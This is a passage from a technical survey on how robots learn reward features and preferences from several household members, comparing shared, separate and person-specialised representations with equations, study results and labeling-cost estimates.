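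The participants' guesses about other people may apply better to robots. They tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Someone who doesn't realise that her way of seeing the kitchen is unusual has no reason to mention it, so a robot can't count on people to tell it which features set them apart.

### Twelve people, a knife and a stove

More direct evidence comes from Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, who studied how circumstances change the importance of a feature. Distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is cold. Their robot learns what they call a calibrated feature:

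$$\phi'_i(s) = f_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the plain feature, such as distance from the stove, and $f_i$ is a small neural network that adjusts it based on the rest of the scene $s$. With the stove off, $f_i$ should return the same value at every distance. To teach $f_i$, a person compares two scenes and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference. The network learns from these answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. The robot then learns reward weights for the calibrated features as usual.

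In simulation, this helped the robot learn new rewards from very few answers. On one task, where heat changed the importance of stove distance, the robot predicted 80 per cent of preferences correctly after five preference queries. The best of several networks that had learned a representation from preference answers alone reached 65 per cent. The gap was smaller, at 4 to 9 percentage points, when context affected all three features in a task. The method also had an advantage in the single-feature test because the simulated user told the robot which feature to ask about.

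Forsey-Smerek and colleagues then had 12 people, aged 22 to 65, teach a robot their own preferences, something few of the studies described so far have done. They taught it how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to keep its hand from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. Participants first wrote down what they wanted. For distance from a person, six gave some version of "the sharper, the farther", and the other six described five variants. One wanted a zone of personal space that no utensil could enter. Another didn't care where the spoon and spatula went but wanted the fork and knife kept outside a certain range. For the stove, seven people gave the general rule and five had their own versions. One of those five wanted the hand to stay farther from a hotter stove unless it was holding a spatula.

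These counts are imprecise because a single reviewer sorted the descriptions, putting the vague ones together and most of the detailed ones in groups of their own. Two people who stated the general rule and added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp therefore counted as a separate group. The instructions also named the feature and the circumstance that might affect it, so participants had little chance to show that they were paying attention to something else. The study mostly found differences in the shape of a feature and provided little evidence about which features people would have chosen themselves.

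A difference in shape calls for separate representations if the reward is a weighted sum, because no weight turns a gradual decline into a sharp boundary. But with a more flexible reward function for each person, like SIRL's, a robot could use the same distance, sharpness and heat features for everyone and learn each person's curve from their preferences, though each person would have to answer more questions. Most of the 12 participants could probably have used the same underlying features. The spatula exception is harder to accommodate because it makes stove distance depend on something that most of the other participants left out.

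On a scale from 4 to 28, participants rated the features they had taught at 22.7 and plain distance at 12.3. But nobody rated a feature that another participant had taught, so the study shows that people can teach a personal feature, but not how much better it is than someone else's. Some of the improvement may have come from the general rule about sharp objects, which one person could have taught for everyone.

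### Teaching a feature by leading the arm

A robot can learn what "far enough from the laptop" means to Ana from a feature trace, like the one Ben could give for distance from people. Ana guides the arm away from above the laptop until she is comfortable with the distance. She doesn't have to put numbers on dozens of arm positions, which people are bad at. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network $\phi$ on several such traces using two rules.

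The first rule is that the feature's value should fall along every trace. Each earlier state ranks above each later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in one of their experiments, supplies 465 ordered pairs. The second rule is that all traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Without it, one trace could run from 5 down to 4 and another from 1 down to 0, and the robot couldn't compare values between them. The training loss combines the two:

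$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered pairs}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; c \sum_{\text{matched pairs}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

Here $P(s \succ s')$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the feature is stronger in state $s$ than in $s'$, and $c$ sets the balance between the rules. A matched pair is two starting states or two end states. The loss from matched pairs is smallest when the network gives each state a 50 per cent chance of having the higher value.

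The second rule also causes a problem when a robot mixes traces from different people. Suppose Ana is comfortable once the mug is 20 cm from the laptop, while Chloe wants 40 cm. Pooling their traces matches Ana's end point with Chloe's, which trains the network to treat 20 cm and 40 cm alike. But Chloe's traces pass through 20 cm on the way to 40 cm, which also trains it to rank the feature as stronger at 20 cm. With one pair of each kind and $c = 1$, the loss is smallest when the network gives a probability of two-thirds to the feature being stronger at 20 cm. Chloe's traces alone would push that probability towards one, and for Ana it should be a half. The majority got its way completely in the vote over Ben's feature, but here the network learns a blurred boundary that matches neither person's preference. Learning from each person separately prevents both outcomes.

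Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues first had an expert teach six features to a seven-jointed arm, and tested the learned features on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. The network learned distance from the table and from the laptop well after four traces. A feature that covered two objects and the space between them needed more traces, and the network still learned only its general shape. They also had to train on either positions or orientations, because the network picked up spurious correlations when it received both. Even with this method, a designer may have to decide in advance which kind of input a person's feature depends on.

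Twelve people who were new to the method then gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant ($p = 0.096$), although the researchers caution that this doesn't mean the two were equally good. All 12 people had a technical background. The researchers had chosen the features, so the study tested whether people can convey a feature described to them, which is easier than working out their own.

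When an expert taught the robot a missing feature, the robot learned a reward that generalised better than one a network learned from demonstrations, using largely raw positions, even though the network had more data. The benefit was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation, which fits the lower alignment scores of noisy features in the 2024 paper by Bobu and colleagues. Noise is a bigger problem for separate representations than for shared ones. When several people teach the same feature, their clumsy movements partly cancel out. If Ana teaches her own feature, other people's views don't affect it, but the robot has only her traces to learn from.

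A newcomer can also use traces to introduce a feature. When the robot's existing features explain a push too poorly, it asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then updates the weight using the original push. A guest who wants the coffee kept away from the curtains could add that feature on her first visit. The procedure would also work with a shared list, but it would make the list longer for everybody else.

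### Editing features with words

Someone who worries about coffee near electronics would have to give traces for the laptop and the phone, and more when she buys a tablet. A sentence is quicker. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses typed corrections to edit a robot's list of features. It alternates between choosing features and fitting weights:

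$$\phi^{k+1} = \arg\max_{\phi} P(\phi \mid \phi^k, \ell^k), \qquad w^{k+1} = \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid \mathcal{D}, \phi^{k+1})$$

In round $k$, the person watches the robot and types a correction $\ell^k$. The robot uses it to revise the features while ignoring the weights. It then fixes the features and fits the weights to a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$. FLEX separates these steps because many different lists of features can explain one demonstration, whereas a correction like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" identifies the object that matters. But some corrections involve both features and weights. A person who types "Stay even further away from the laptop" is asking for a change in weight, and FLEX ignores that part of the correction.

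A language model chooses the new features in three steps. It first checks whether the existing list covers the correction, and if not, it names a new feature and writes code to compute it. Next, it infers the intention behind the correction and broadens any feature that is too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes each feature that no longer seems relevant.

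A scripted example shows why a list needs all three. A user mistakenly tells the robot to go near a bowl, then asks it not to spill on the laptop, and later tells it to forget the bowl. A phone then appears beside the laptop. The robot has no feature for the phone, but it avoids both objects, so the user is satisfied. The missing feature becomes apparent only when someone takes the laptop away. Ben's robot went wrong at the stove in the same way, but here the user can fix the problem with a sentence.

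The researchers tested FLEX on a small grid with seven kinds of faulty feature list. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Lists everything, then removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
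| One request for a whole new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In a test where a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features built up. However, in 105 separate trials of each type of edit, all in scenes with only a few objects, the language model made mistakes in 8.6 per cent of additions, 5.7 per cent of generalisations and 3.8 per cent of removals. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six involves at least one wrong edit.

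Such mistakes are at least easy to find. If the robot spills coffee on Ana's phone, someone can open her list, see "distance to laptop" and broaden it. A shared list of named features would be just as readable, but keeping the lists separate means a repair affects only one person. If the household shared one list, Ana's request to forget the bowl would also remove it for Chloe, who might have had a good reason to mention it.

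Twelve people then used FLEX and two of the alternatives to correct a simulated arm. Their ratings for task performance, understanding of their intentions and freedom from unwanted side effects were significantly higher for FLEX than for the method that only adds features. Between FLEX and the method that starts from a full list, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant. In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and the robot again learned the intended reward. But all the preferences were preset and sensible, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and participants could watch the ideal motion before describing what was wrong. Like the trace study, this study tested how well people can pass on a preference that someone else has chosen.

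### Whether the language model is a shared representation in disguise

Giving each person a separate representation could mean that each person has to teach the robot from nothing. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that better-structured representations align better with people but always require more human effort. Language models seem to weaken that trade-off. Ana doesn't have to teach the robot what a laptop is, or that laptops and phones are both electronic, because the language model supplies this knowledge along with the code.

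But the language model applies the same knowledge to Ben and Chloe. FLEX's derivation treats every possible human representation as equally likely before the correction. In practice, the language model replaces this calculation and assigns some interpretations far higher probability than others. If Ana says "Don't spill on my laptop" because her unfinished thesis is on it, the robot may well start protecting everyone's electronics, including calculators. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's common sense works well for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

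FLEX's prompt restricts the language model to generalising by properties that appear in the description of the scene. In one example, the laptop is rectangular, metal and electronic, and the bowl is wooden, lightweight, round and dishware. Someone who groups the bowl with other things she inherited from her grandmother can't teach the robot that category unless a designer has listed it. The prompt for the robot arm also contains sample code for a distance feature that ignores anything more than 0.4 units (apparently metres) from the object. If the language model copies that number, Chloe gets the 40 cm she wants, but Ana gets twice the distance she needs. Participants in the study with the knife and the stove described this kind of difference.

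Still, a common starting point constrains people less than a shared representation does. A FLEX user can keep adding and removing features until her list looks nothing like another user's, whereas a SIRL user has to work with a frozen embedding. FLEX users share a vocabulary and a set of first guesses. How much this constrains them depends on how hard it is to override a guess, which the FLEX experiments don't show because no participant had an unusual preference to teach. A better test would recruit people whose preferences run against common sense and compare the number of corrections they need with the number everyone else needs.

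Until someone runs that test, language models are only a partial answer to the objection that separate representations take too much teaching. They save the most teaching on features that nearly everyone uses, such as distance from electronics, which a household could have shared anyway. For the person with the spatula exception, the language model's first guess is likely to be wrong, so she may still have to lead the arm by hand.

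## The case for a shared representation specialised to each person

FLEX's language model gives everyone the same first guesses, but nobody can inspect those guesses as a list. The third option makes the common part explicit by having the robot learn one set of dimensions from the whole household. The robot then adapts this set to each person, who may stretch a dimension, ignore it or combine it with another. If people do differ in this way, Ana can have features that fit her and still benefit from what Ben taught the robot. Psychologists proposed this account of how people differ long before it was used in robotics.

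### One map, stretched differently for each person

In multidimensional scaling, a researcher collects judgements of how similar things are and places the things on a map, with similar ones close together. When several people judge, the researcher has to decide how to handle their disagreements. Willem Heiser recounts in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society that researchers usually averaged the judgements and treated the differences as random. Tucker and Messick instead made a separate map for each of several viewpoints. J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang objected in 1970 that this was little better than mapping each person separately. "It would be very surprising", they wrote, "if the various configurations had no structure in common."

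Their alternative was individual differences scaling, or INDSCAL. (C. B. Horan had submitted the same model to a journal in 1964, but he died in a road accident before finishing his doctorate, and the paper came out only in 1969.) In INDSCAL, the distance between objects $j$ and $k$ for person $i$ is

$$d_i(j,k) = \sqrt{\sum_t w_{it}\,(x_{jt}-x_{kt})^2}$$

Here $x_{jt}$ is the position of object $j$ on dimension $t$ of the common map, and $w_{it}$ is how much that dimension stands out for person $i$. The positions are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ. A large weight stretches the map along a dimension, and a weight of zero flattens it, so the person ignores that dimension. These weights describe what stands out to people and shouldn't be negative, unlike reward weights, which describe what people want and can have either sign.

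Suppose the objects are three paths for the mug. Path A passes 10 cm from the laptop and 10 cm from the nearest person. Path B passes 20 cm from the laptop and 40 cm from the person, and path C passes 40 cm from the laptop and 20 cm from the person. In units of 10 cm, their positions are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2). Let Ana and Ben notice both distances to different degrees, with Ana's weights being 4 for the laptop and 1 for the person, and Ben's being 1 for the laptop and 4 for the person.

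| Pair of paths | Distance for Ana | Distance for Ben | Distance with their average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.6 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| A and C | 6.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| B and C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the robot asks which two paths are most alike, Ana picks A and B, while Ben picks A and C. A model that gave both of them the average weights would predict B and C, which neither of them chose. When nine people outvoted Ben on a similarity query, the robot had a single distance between each pair of paths, so it could not fit both his answer and theirs. With separate weights for each person, the same representation can fit both answers, although the robot needs enough answers from each person to estimate the weights.

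The differences between people also help to identify the dimensions. A researcher can rotate one person's map without changing any distances, so its axes have no particular meaning. If two people stretch the same map along different axes, a rotated version will generally no longer fit them both. Unkel, Gower and Trendafilov (2013), in *On the Procrustean analogue of individual differences scaling (INDSCAL)*, describe this resistance to rotation as a basic property of the model. This property could help a robot separate tilt from laptop clearance in an embedding that had mixed the two, and people could then name and edit the features. The scale of each axis remains arbitrary, because doubling everybody's coordinates on it and dividing their weights for it by four leaves the distances unchanged.

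Carroll and Chang fitted the model with an algorithm that holds the positions fixed and finds the best weights by linear regression, then holds the weights fixed and improves the positions, and repeats until the estimates settle. Sometimes the estimates don't settle, and the algorithm produces dimensions that are almost copies of each other, with enormous weights. Unkel and colleagues regard this as a sign that the data don't suit the model and advise against forcing a solution. A robot's designer could take it as a warning that the people in a household may not share dimensions.

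INDSCAL lets people stretch or ignore dimensions but not combine them. Imagine a guest who judges a path only by the total space around the mug, adding the two distances together. Paths B and C both score 6, so they look identical to her, while A scores 2. No choice of INDSCAL weights can reproduce this. The squared distance between B and C is $4w_1 + 4w_2$, which is zero only if both weights are zero, and then A looks the same as the others too. In 1972 Carroll and Chang therefore proposed a more general model, IDIOSCAL, which replaces each person's list of weights with a matrix $M_i$:

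$$d_i(j,k)^2 = (x_j - x_k)^\top M_i\,(x_j - x_k)$$

If every entry of $M_i$ is 1, the model describes this guest exactly. But with four dimensions, the robot has to estimate ten numbers for each person instead of four, and with 32 dimensions, 528 instead of 32. The axes also lose their fixed orientation, because a person's matrix can undo any rotation.

The common map doesn't have to come first. Unkel and colleagues describe a version that starts with a finished map for each person and looks for the common one behind them, by minimising

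$$\sum_i \lVert X_i Q_i - G W_i \rVert^2$$

Each row of $X_i$ gives one object's position on person $i$'s map, $Q_i$ rotates that map, $G$ is the common map and $W_i$ holds the person's stretches. The rotation is necessary because the first column of Ana's map may not mean the same thing as the first column of Ben's. A household that began with separate representations could use this method to merge them, provided the robot could compute everyone's features for the same set of trajectories. People wouldn't have to teach the robot anything again, but they would already have done the duplicate teaching.

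### A set of reward weights for each person

Machine-learning researchers apply the same idea to rewards. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives the usual form for language models that adapt to their users. For a robot's trajectories it reads

$$R_i(\xi) = \lambda_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

This is the earlier weighted sum, with one neural network computing the features for everyone. Researchers call each person's list of reward weights, $\lambda_i$, a head. Training adjusts the network and all the heads together to make everyone's recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to more than two options. The multi-task network that performed poorly in SIRL's simulations had a similar design.

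A low-rank reward model expresses the same idea as a table, with a row for each person, a column for each behaviour and a reward in every cell. If everyone's reward depends on the same four features, each person's row is a weighted sum of the same four rows, and the table has a rank of at most 4. For 100 people and 1,000 behaviours, the full table has 100,000 cells, but the low-rank version needs only four reward weights per person and four feature values per behaviour, or 4,400 numbers. Because the same four weights determine a person's reward for every behaviour, the robot can estimate her reward for behaviours she has never judged.

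Kang attributes models of this kind to Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) and Bose and colleagues (2025), who report that these models outperform those without personalisation. But Kang also cites Rezk and colleagues (2025), who found that models without personalisation often did as well or better. All three studies concern language models, so they offer little guidance about robots, except that a head for each person doesn't guarantee an improvement.

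The features in such a model can be hard to interpret, because many different sets of features produce the same rewards. Suppose Ana gives clearance a weight of 2 and tilt a weight of −1. A network that computes "clearance plus tilt" and "clearance minus tilt" gives her the same rewards, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The same is true for everyone else, so preference answers can't be used to distinguish the two versions. INDSCAL largely avoids this problem because people can only stretch its axes, while a linear head can undo any mixing of the features. If Ana asks the robot to forget about tilt, there may be no single number to delete.

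### Inferring a person from a few answers

A head for each person still requires some fitting whenever somebody new arrives. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a second network in advance to do this work. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), summarises each person as a short list of numbers $z$. The reward $r(s, z)$ depends on the state $s$ and on $z$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into predicted answers as usual.

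Nobody tells the robot what $z$ is. An encoder network takes a few of a person's answers, $D_i$, and returns a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_i)$. The robot draws a $z$ from this distribution and uses it to predict the person's answers. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward network together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_i)}\big[\log P(\text{answer} \mid z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_i)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

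The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises distributions that are far from a common starting distribution $p(z)$, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Once trained, the encoder can estimate a newcomer's $z$ from her answers to a few preference queries, without retraining. The spread of the distribution also shows how unsure the robot is about her, so it can choose queries that would reduce its uncertainty. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, choosing queries this way achieved the same performance with half as many queries.

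They tested VPL on four robot tasks, all in simulation and with simulated users:

- In a maze, users guided a moving point to the location they preferred out of two, or out of ten in a harder version.
- On a tabletop, a robot arm moved a box to one of two places.
- In a simulated home, a mobile robot chose which of five places to put a bowl.
- In a simulated kitchen, a robot put away objects for users who sorted them either by material or by function.

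The two household tasks were simpler than they sound because ready-made routines handled the movement. The robot only had to make one choice, such as between the desk and the sofa.

VPL succeeded more often than the alternatives, which included a pooled reward model. In the maze, the pooled model averaged the users' goals and led the robot to a place that suited none of them. In the bowl task, the pooled model adopted the majority's choice, the desk, while VPL recovered a different ranking for each of the five users. VPL also did much better than the alternatives with 100 users. When the robot put objects away, more queries helped it identify users more accurately, because some queries concerned objects that everyone put in the same place and so gave no information about $z$.

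These are good results for people who want different outcomes, but they give little information about people who notice different things. The simulated users differed only in where they wanted something to go or how they sorted it, so the summary $z$ only had to identify a goal or a sorting rule. In a kitchen with real people, it might also have to capture how near to the laptop is too near, or that a spatula is an exception. Poddar and colleagues did test noisy answers, but with a language model, which still outperformed earlier methods when they reversed a quarter of the answers it used to infer a user's preferences.

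VPL can also fail without an obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows examples in which the encoder gives users with different preferences almost the same $z$, a problem called posterior collapse. The penalty in VPL's objective encourages this because it falls to zero when everyone is given the starting distribution. If the reward network predicts tolerably well without $z$, training may end in this state, leaving the robot with a pooled reward model that only appears to be personalised. Poddar and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for one of their two language datasets, which removes this incentive but also the protection against memorising individuals.

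### Personal weights and personal features

Linear heads and low-rank models change how much each feature counts for a person, but leave the features alone. They are therefore a shared representation with personal reward weights, which is the first of the three options that Bobu and colleagues list. Their third option asks the robot to adapt the features themselves until they match what each person represents:

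$$\phi_i(\xi) = T_i\big(\phi(\xi)\big), \qquad R_i(\xi) = w_i^\top \phi_i(\xi)$$

$T_i$ is a personal transformation that selects, stretches or combines the shared features. The reward weights $w_i$ then apply to the result.

When $T_i$ is a matrix, the reward can be written as $(T_i^\top w_i)^\top \phi(\xi)$, which is again a linear head, with $\lambda_i = T_i^\top w_i$. Preference answers reveal only the product $T_i^\top w_i$, so they can't show whether Ana fails to notice how close the mug passes to people or notices and doesn't mind. For a single task, the robot should do the same thing in either case.

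The robot needs to know which features Ana notices as well as what she wants, because her preferences can change. Suppose its transformation for her selects tilt and laptop clearance from the four shared features, and she then asks it to carry soup. It has to relearn only two reward weights instead of four, and it can't mistake distance from people for laptop clearance because it no longer considers distance from people. But if Ana had noticed people all along and just didn't mind cold coffee passing near them, the selection would prevent the robot from learning that she does mind with hot soup.

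A robot could use INDSCAL to fit a set of weights for each person, then use those weights to decide which features to keep. The weights come from similarity judgements, which don't require anyone to like or dislike what they see. This would work less well if people's preferences influenced their similarity answers, as may have happened in the SIRL study. None of the robot studies described so far has tried this approach, since those that used similarity queries fitted one embedding to everyone's answers.

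A linear change can't produce some personal features. Suppose Ana's feature is zero beyond her 20 cm limit and Chloe's is zero beyond her 40 cm limit. At 30 cm, Ana's feature is zero and Chloe's isn't, and multiplying zero by any reward weight still gives zero. The robot could instead use distance as the shared feature and learn a cut-off for each person.

The calibrated features in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study have this structure, with a plain feature followed by a learned adjustment, although each participant taught the adjustments independently. VPL could also learn a personal cut-off, because its reward network receives both $z$ and the state and can use $z$ to shift a threshold. But VPL doesn't separate a person's features from her reward weights. If the robot gets Chloe's reward wrong, she has no list of features to correct, and what the robot learned in one task about what she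 considers "too close" won't automatically carry over to the next.

### When differences reveal the shared features

If a robot learns its shared features from preferences, the people who teach it have to want sufficiently different things. Suppose the two true features are laptop clearance and distance from people, and everyone gives them reward weights of 1 and 2. A path that scores 1 on each has a reward of $1 + 2 = 3$. A distorted representation might give the path a laptop clearance of 3 and a distance from people of 0, and the reward would still be 3. More generally, the network can add any multiple of $(2, -1)$ to the features of any path without changing its reward, because $1 \times 2 + 2 \times (-1) = 0$, so no number of preference answers from these people will reveal the distortion.

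A matrix makes the problem easy to detect. Multiply each person's weights by each other in every combination, and average the results over people:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros mean that a distortion in the direction $(2, -1)$ is invisible to everyone. Now suppose half of the people have weights of 2 and 1 instead:

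$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} G \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 4.5$$

The value 4.5 is the average squared change in people's rewards when the distortion is one unit of $(2, -1)$. Since it isn't zero, the robot can detect the distortion from their answers. No other direction gives zero either, so $G$ has full rank. The robot can then in principle recover the features, up to mixing that the person-specific heads can undo.

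Kang requires only that the users' reward weights cover every direction in which a change to the representation could alter someone's best option. Full rank is sufficient but not necessary, because directions that never affect a decision don't matter. When the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate, with some randomness, has limited total regret, however long it runs. Regret is the reward that a user loses because the learner ranks the wrong option first. When the condition fails, according to Kang, the total regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For learning from a fixed set of answers, Kang finds that expected regret falls exponentially as the number of answers grows.

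The negative result is harder to interpret than the positive one. Kang considers a fixed set of users and assumes that each user's best option beats the next best by some minimum margin. A distortion that barely changes anyone's rewards can't overcome that margin, so nobody's best option changes. Under these assumptions, it is difficult to see how the diversity condition could fail. Kang's bound for a fixed set of answers depends only on the margin and some technical assumptions, not on the diversity condition.

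The invisible distortion doesn't affect the people who taught the robot, since it changes none of their rewards, but it harms newcomers. A guest who cares only about her laptop should give the path in the example a reward of 1, but the distorted representation gives it 3, so the robot may carry the coffee too close to her screen. Full rank is therefore the more useful requirement for a household that expects guests. Kang compares this requirement to a condition in research on transfer learning, where the training tasks have to cover all the directions that later tasks will need.

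Ana, Ben and Chloe don't meet this requirement. The invented reward weights below match their preferences and are negative for quantities they want to keep low.

| | Tilt | Laptop clearance | Distance from people | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the network adds 2 to a path's tilt and 1 to each of the other features, nobody's reward changes. Three people's answers can reveal at most three directions, so they can't fully determine four features, even though each feature matters to at least one person. Answers from a guest who cared only about tilt would reveal the distortion. People don't have to disagree about every feature. Ana and Ben give tilt the same weight, which does no harm because their other weights differ.

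Kang's simulations include only populations that are diverse enough. With 10 users and 10 features, the learner made most of its errors early, and its total regret levelled off well before round 200,000 of 400,000. Kang's check for diversity is weaker than full rank because it adds up the diversity found across the hardest decisions, and this total can be large even if the users' weights leave some directions uncovered.

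A small household can get round the problem in two ways. First, one person's preferences can vary between occasions. Someone who always wants the mug away from the laptop, but wants it low over the table one day and high the next, counts as two people for this purpose. Second, the household can teach the robot features directly, through similarity queries, traces or sentences. Kang's condition applies only to learning from choices, so a trace for tilt is informative however similar everyone's preferences are.

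### Adding a feature that only one person needs

Specialising a shared representation seems to fail for anyone whose feature is missing from it. Suppose Ana and Chloe taught the robot about tilt, laptop clearance and path length before Ben moved in. Ben cares about distance from people, which no combination of those three features can replace when someone walks away from her laptop. Neither a personal head nor any transformation $T_i$ of the shared features can therefore help him.

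This is a decisive objection to a fixed shared representation, but the robot can extend the shared part for the person who needs it:

$$R_i(\xi) = \lambda_i^\top \phi(\xi) + \mu_i\,\psi(\xi)$$

Here $\psi$ is the new feature and $\mu_i$ is its reward weight for person $i$. Ben can teach the robot $\psi$ with a few traces. The robot has to compute $\psi$ from its original observations, because a frozen embedding may have discarded the necessary information. The robot then fits $\mu$ for Ben and leaves it at zero for Ana and Chloe. They don't have to answer queries about a feature they never asked for, and the robot can't mistake $\psi$ for laptop clearance when it learns their rewards. Ben still benefits from what Ana and Chloe taught the robot about tilt.

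If the robot later finds that $\psi$ also helps it predict Chloe's answers, it can offer her the feature without asking for new traces. She may want a different cut-off, but correcting Ben's version should take less work than teaching the feature from scratch. A feature could start out as one person's and join the shared part once several people use it. Feature traces can already add a feature and personal heads can weight it, but none of the studies described here combines the two in a robot that serves several people.

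It is harder for the robot to find out that something is missing, because clearance from laptops can explain Ben's answers while people sit at their laptops. Queries in which people and laptops are apart would expose the gap, and the robot could then ask Ben what it has missed. But the robot doesn't know which paths to show for a quantity nobody has taught it, so it may depend on Ben to object after it has carried the coffee past his elbow.

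## How much teaching each option needs

Ben can object to a passing coffee cup in a moment, but teaching the robot a new feature takes much longer. How much teaching the household has to do depends on how the robot represents its members. Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge the robot by two features, and together they use four. A label is any single piece of teaching, such as the answer to one query. Suppose teaching a feature takes $q$ labels and adapting a finished set of features to one person takes $s$ labels.

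| Option | Labels needed | With $q = 100$ and $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shared representation | $4q$ | 400 |
| Separate representations | $6q$ | 600 |
| Shared, then specialised | $4q + 3s$ | 460 |

Separate learning needs $6q$ labels because two people teach the robot about tilt and two teach it about laptop clearance. Specialising needs fewer labels than separate learning when $4q + 3s < 6q$, or $s < 2q/3$. If $q$ is 100, $s$ must be below about 67. In the CLEA study, people took 27 seconds to answer a query with three options. At that rate, sharing would take the household 3 hours, separate learning 4.5 hours and specialising just under 3.5 hours.

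The threshold depends on how much people's features overlap. If $M$ people use $f$ features each and $F$ different features between them, specialising takes less teaching than separate learning when $s < (f - F/M)\,q$. For ten people who each use two of the same four features, the threshold rises to $1.6q$. If no two people share a feature, $F$ equals $Mf$ and the threshold is zero, so specialising can't save any teaching.

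The table leaves out the answers that the robot needs to fit reward weights, and more features mean more weights. Suppose each weight takes 10 answers. With the shared representation, each person has four weights to fit, including those that turn out to be zero, which adds 120 answers for the household. With separate or specialised representations, each person has only two, which adds 60. The totals become 520 for shared, 660 for separate and 520 for specialised, so specialising now takes no more answers than plain sharing. If the robot then has to learn new weights for a second task, such as carrying soup, the totals are 640, 720 and 580, because specialising needs extra answers only once but saves answers on every later task.

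### What the two costs might be

The value of $q$ varies greatly with the method. In SIRL's simulations, 1,000 similarity answers were enough to teach four features well, or 250 per feature, while 100 answers taught the arm almost nothing. Novices who taught features by leading a simulated arm gave ten traces for each. If $q$ is 10 and $s$ stays at 20, sharing takes 40 labels, separate learning 60 and specialising 100. A trace takes more effort than an answer, so counting them equally makes separate learning look better than it should. Still, people gain less from sharing a feature when it takes less effort to teach.

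The most useful estimate of $s$ comes from work on language models. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute shared features of a text while fitting a separate list of reward weights for each person. Each of their simulated users liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. They then froze the features and fitted weights for 500 new users. About 30 answers from a new user were enough to predict her preferences well. With 10 answers, the model predicted around 70 per cent of them correctly.

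With weights like these, specialising and fitting the reward happen in a single step, so the same 30 answers cover both. At $q = 100$, the household would need 490 labels in total, compared with 600 just to learn separate features. However, real people may answer less consistently than these simulated users, who never made a mistake.

Barreto and colleagues also tried a simpler way of getting the shared features. They trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's answers without recording who gave them, then refitted its last layer for each new user from 10 answers. The refitted models did no better than the unpersonalised one. Training on pooled answers apparently doesn't require a model to preserve the distinctions on which people disagree, so its features were a poor starting point for adapting to one person. A household that wants to pool its members' answers would therefore do better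 to record who gave each one from the beginning.

### How the shared cost spreads over people

In the theory of multi-task representation learning, researchers ask how much one learning problem benefits from the data of others. Each person's reward can count as one problem. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, derive a bound for a newcomer who uses features that other people have taught. Without its constants and logarithms, it reads

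$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{dk}{n_1 N} + \frac{k}{n_2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of raw measurements, $k$ the number of features, $N$ the number of earlier people, $n_1$ the number of labels from each of them, and $n_2$ the number of labels from the newcomer. The error is how much worse the robot's predictions are than the best possible ones.

If there are 100 raw measurements and four features, ten people have given 1,000 labels each, and a newcomer gives 20, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.2. If she taught the robot alone, her error would be of order $d/n_2$, which is 5, and she would need over 400 labels to reduce it to the sum of those two terms. Adding 90 more teachers would reduce the first term to 0.004 but leave the second at 0.2, because hers are the only labels that reduce it. With two features instead of four, both terms would halve, which is the theoretical counterpart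 of the extra answers that four weights need.

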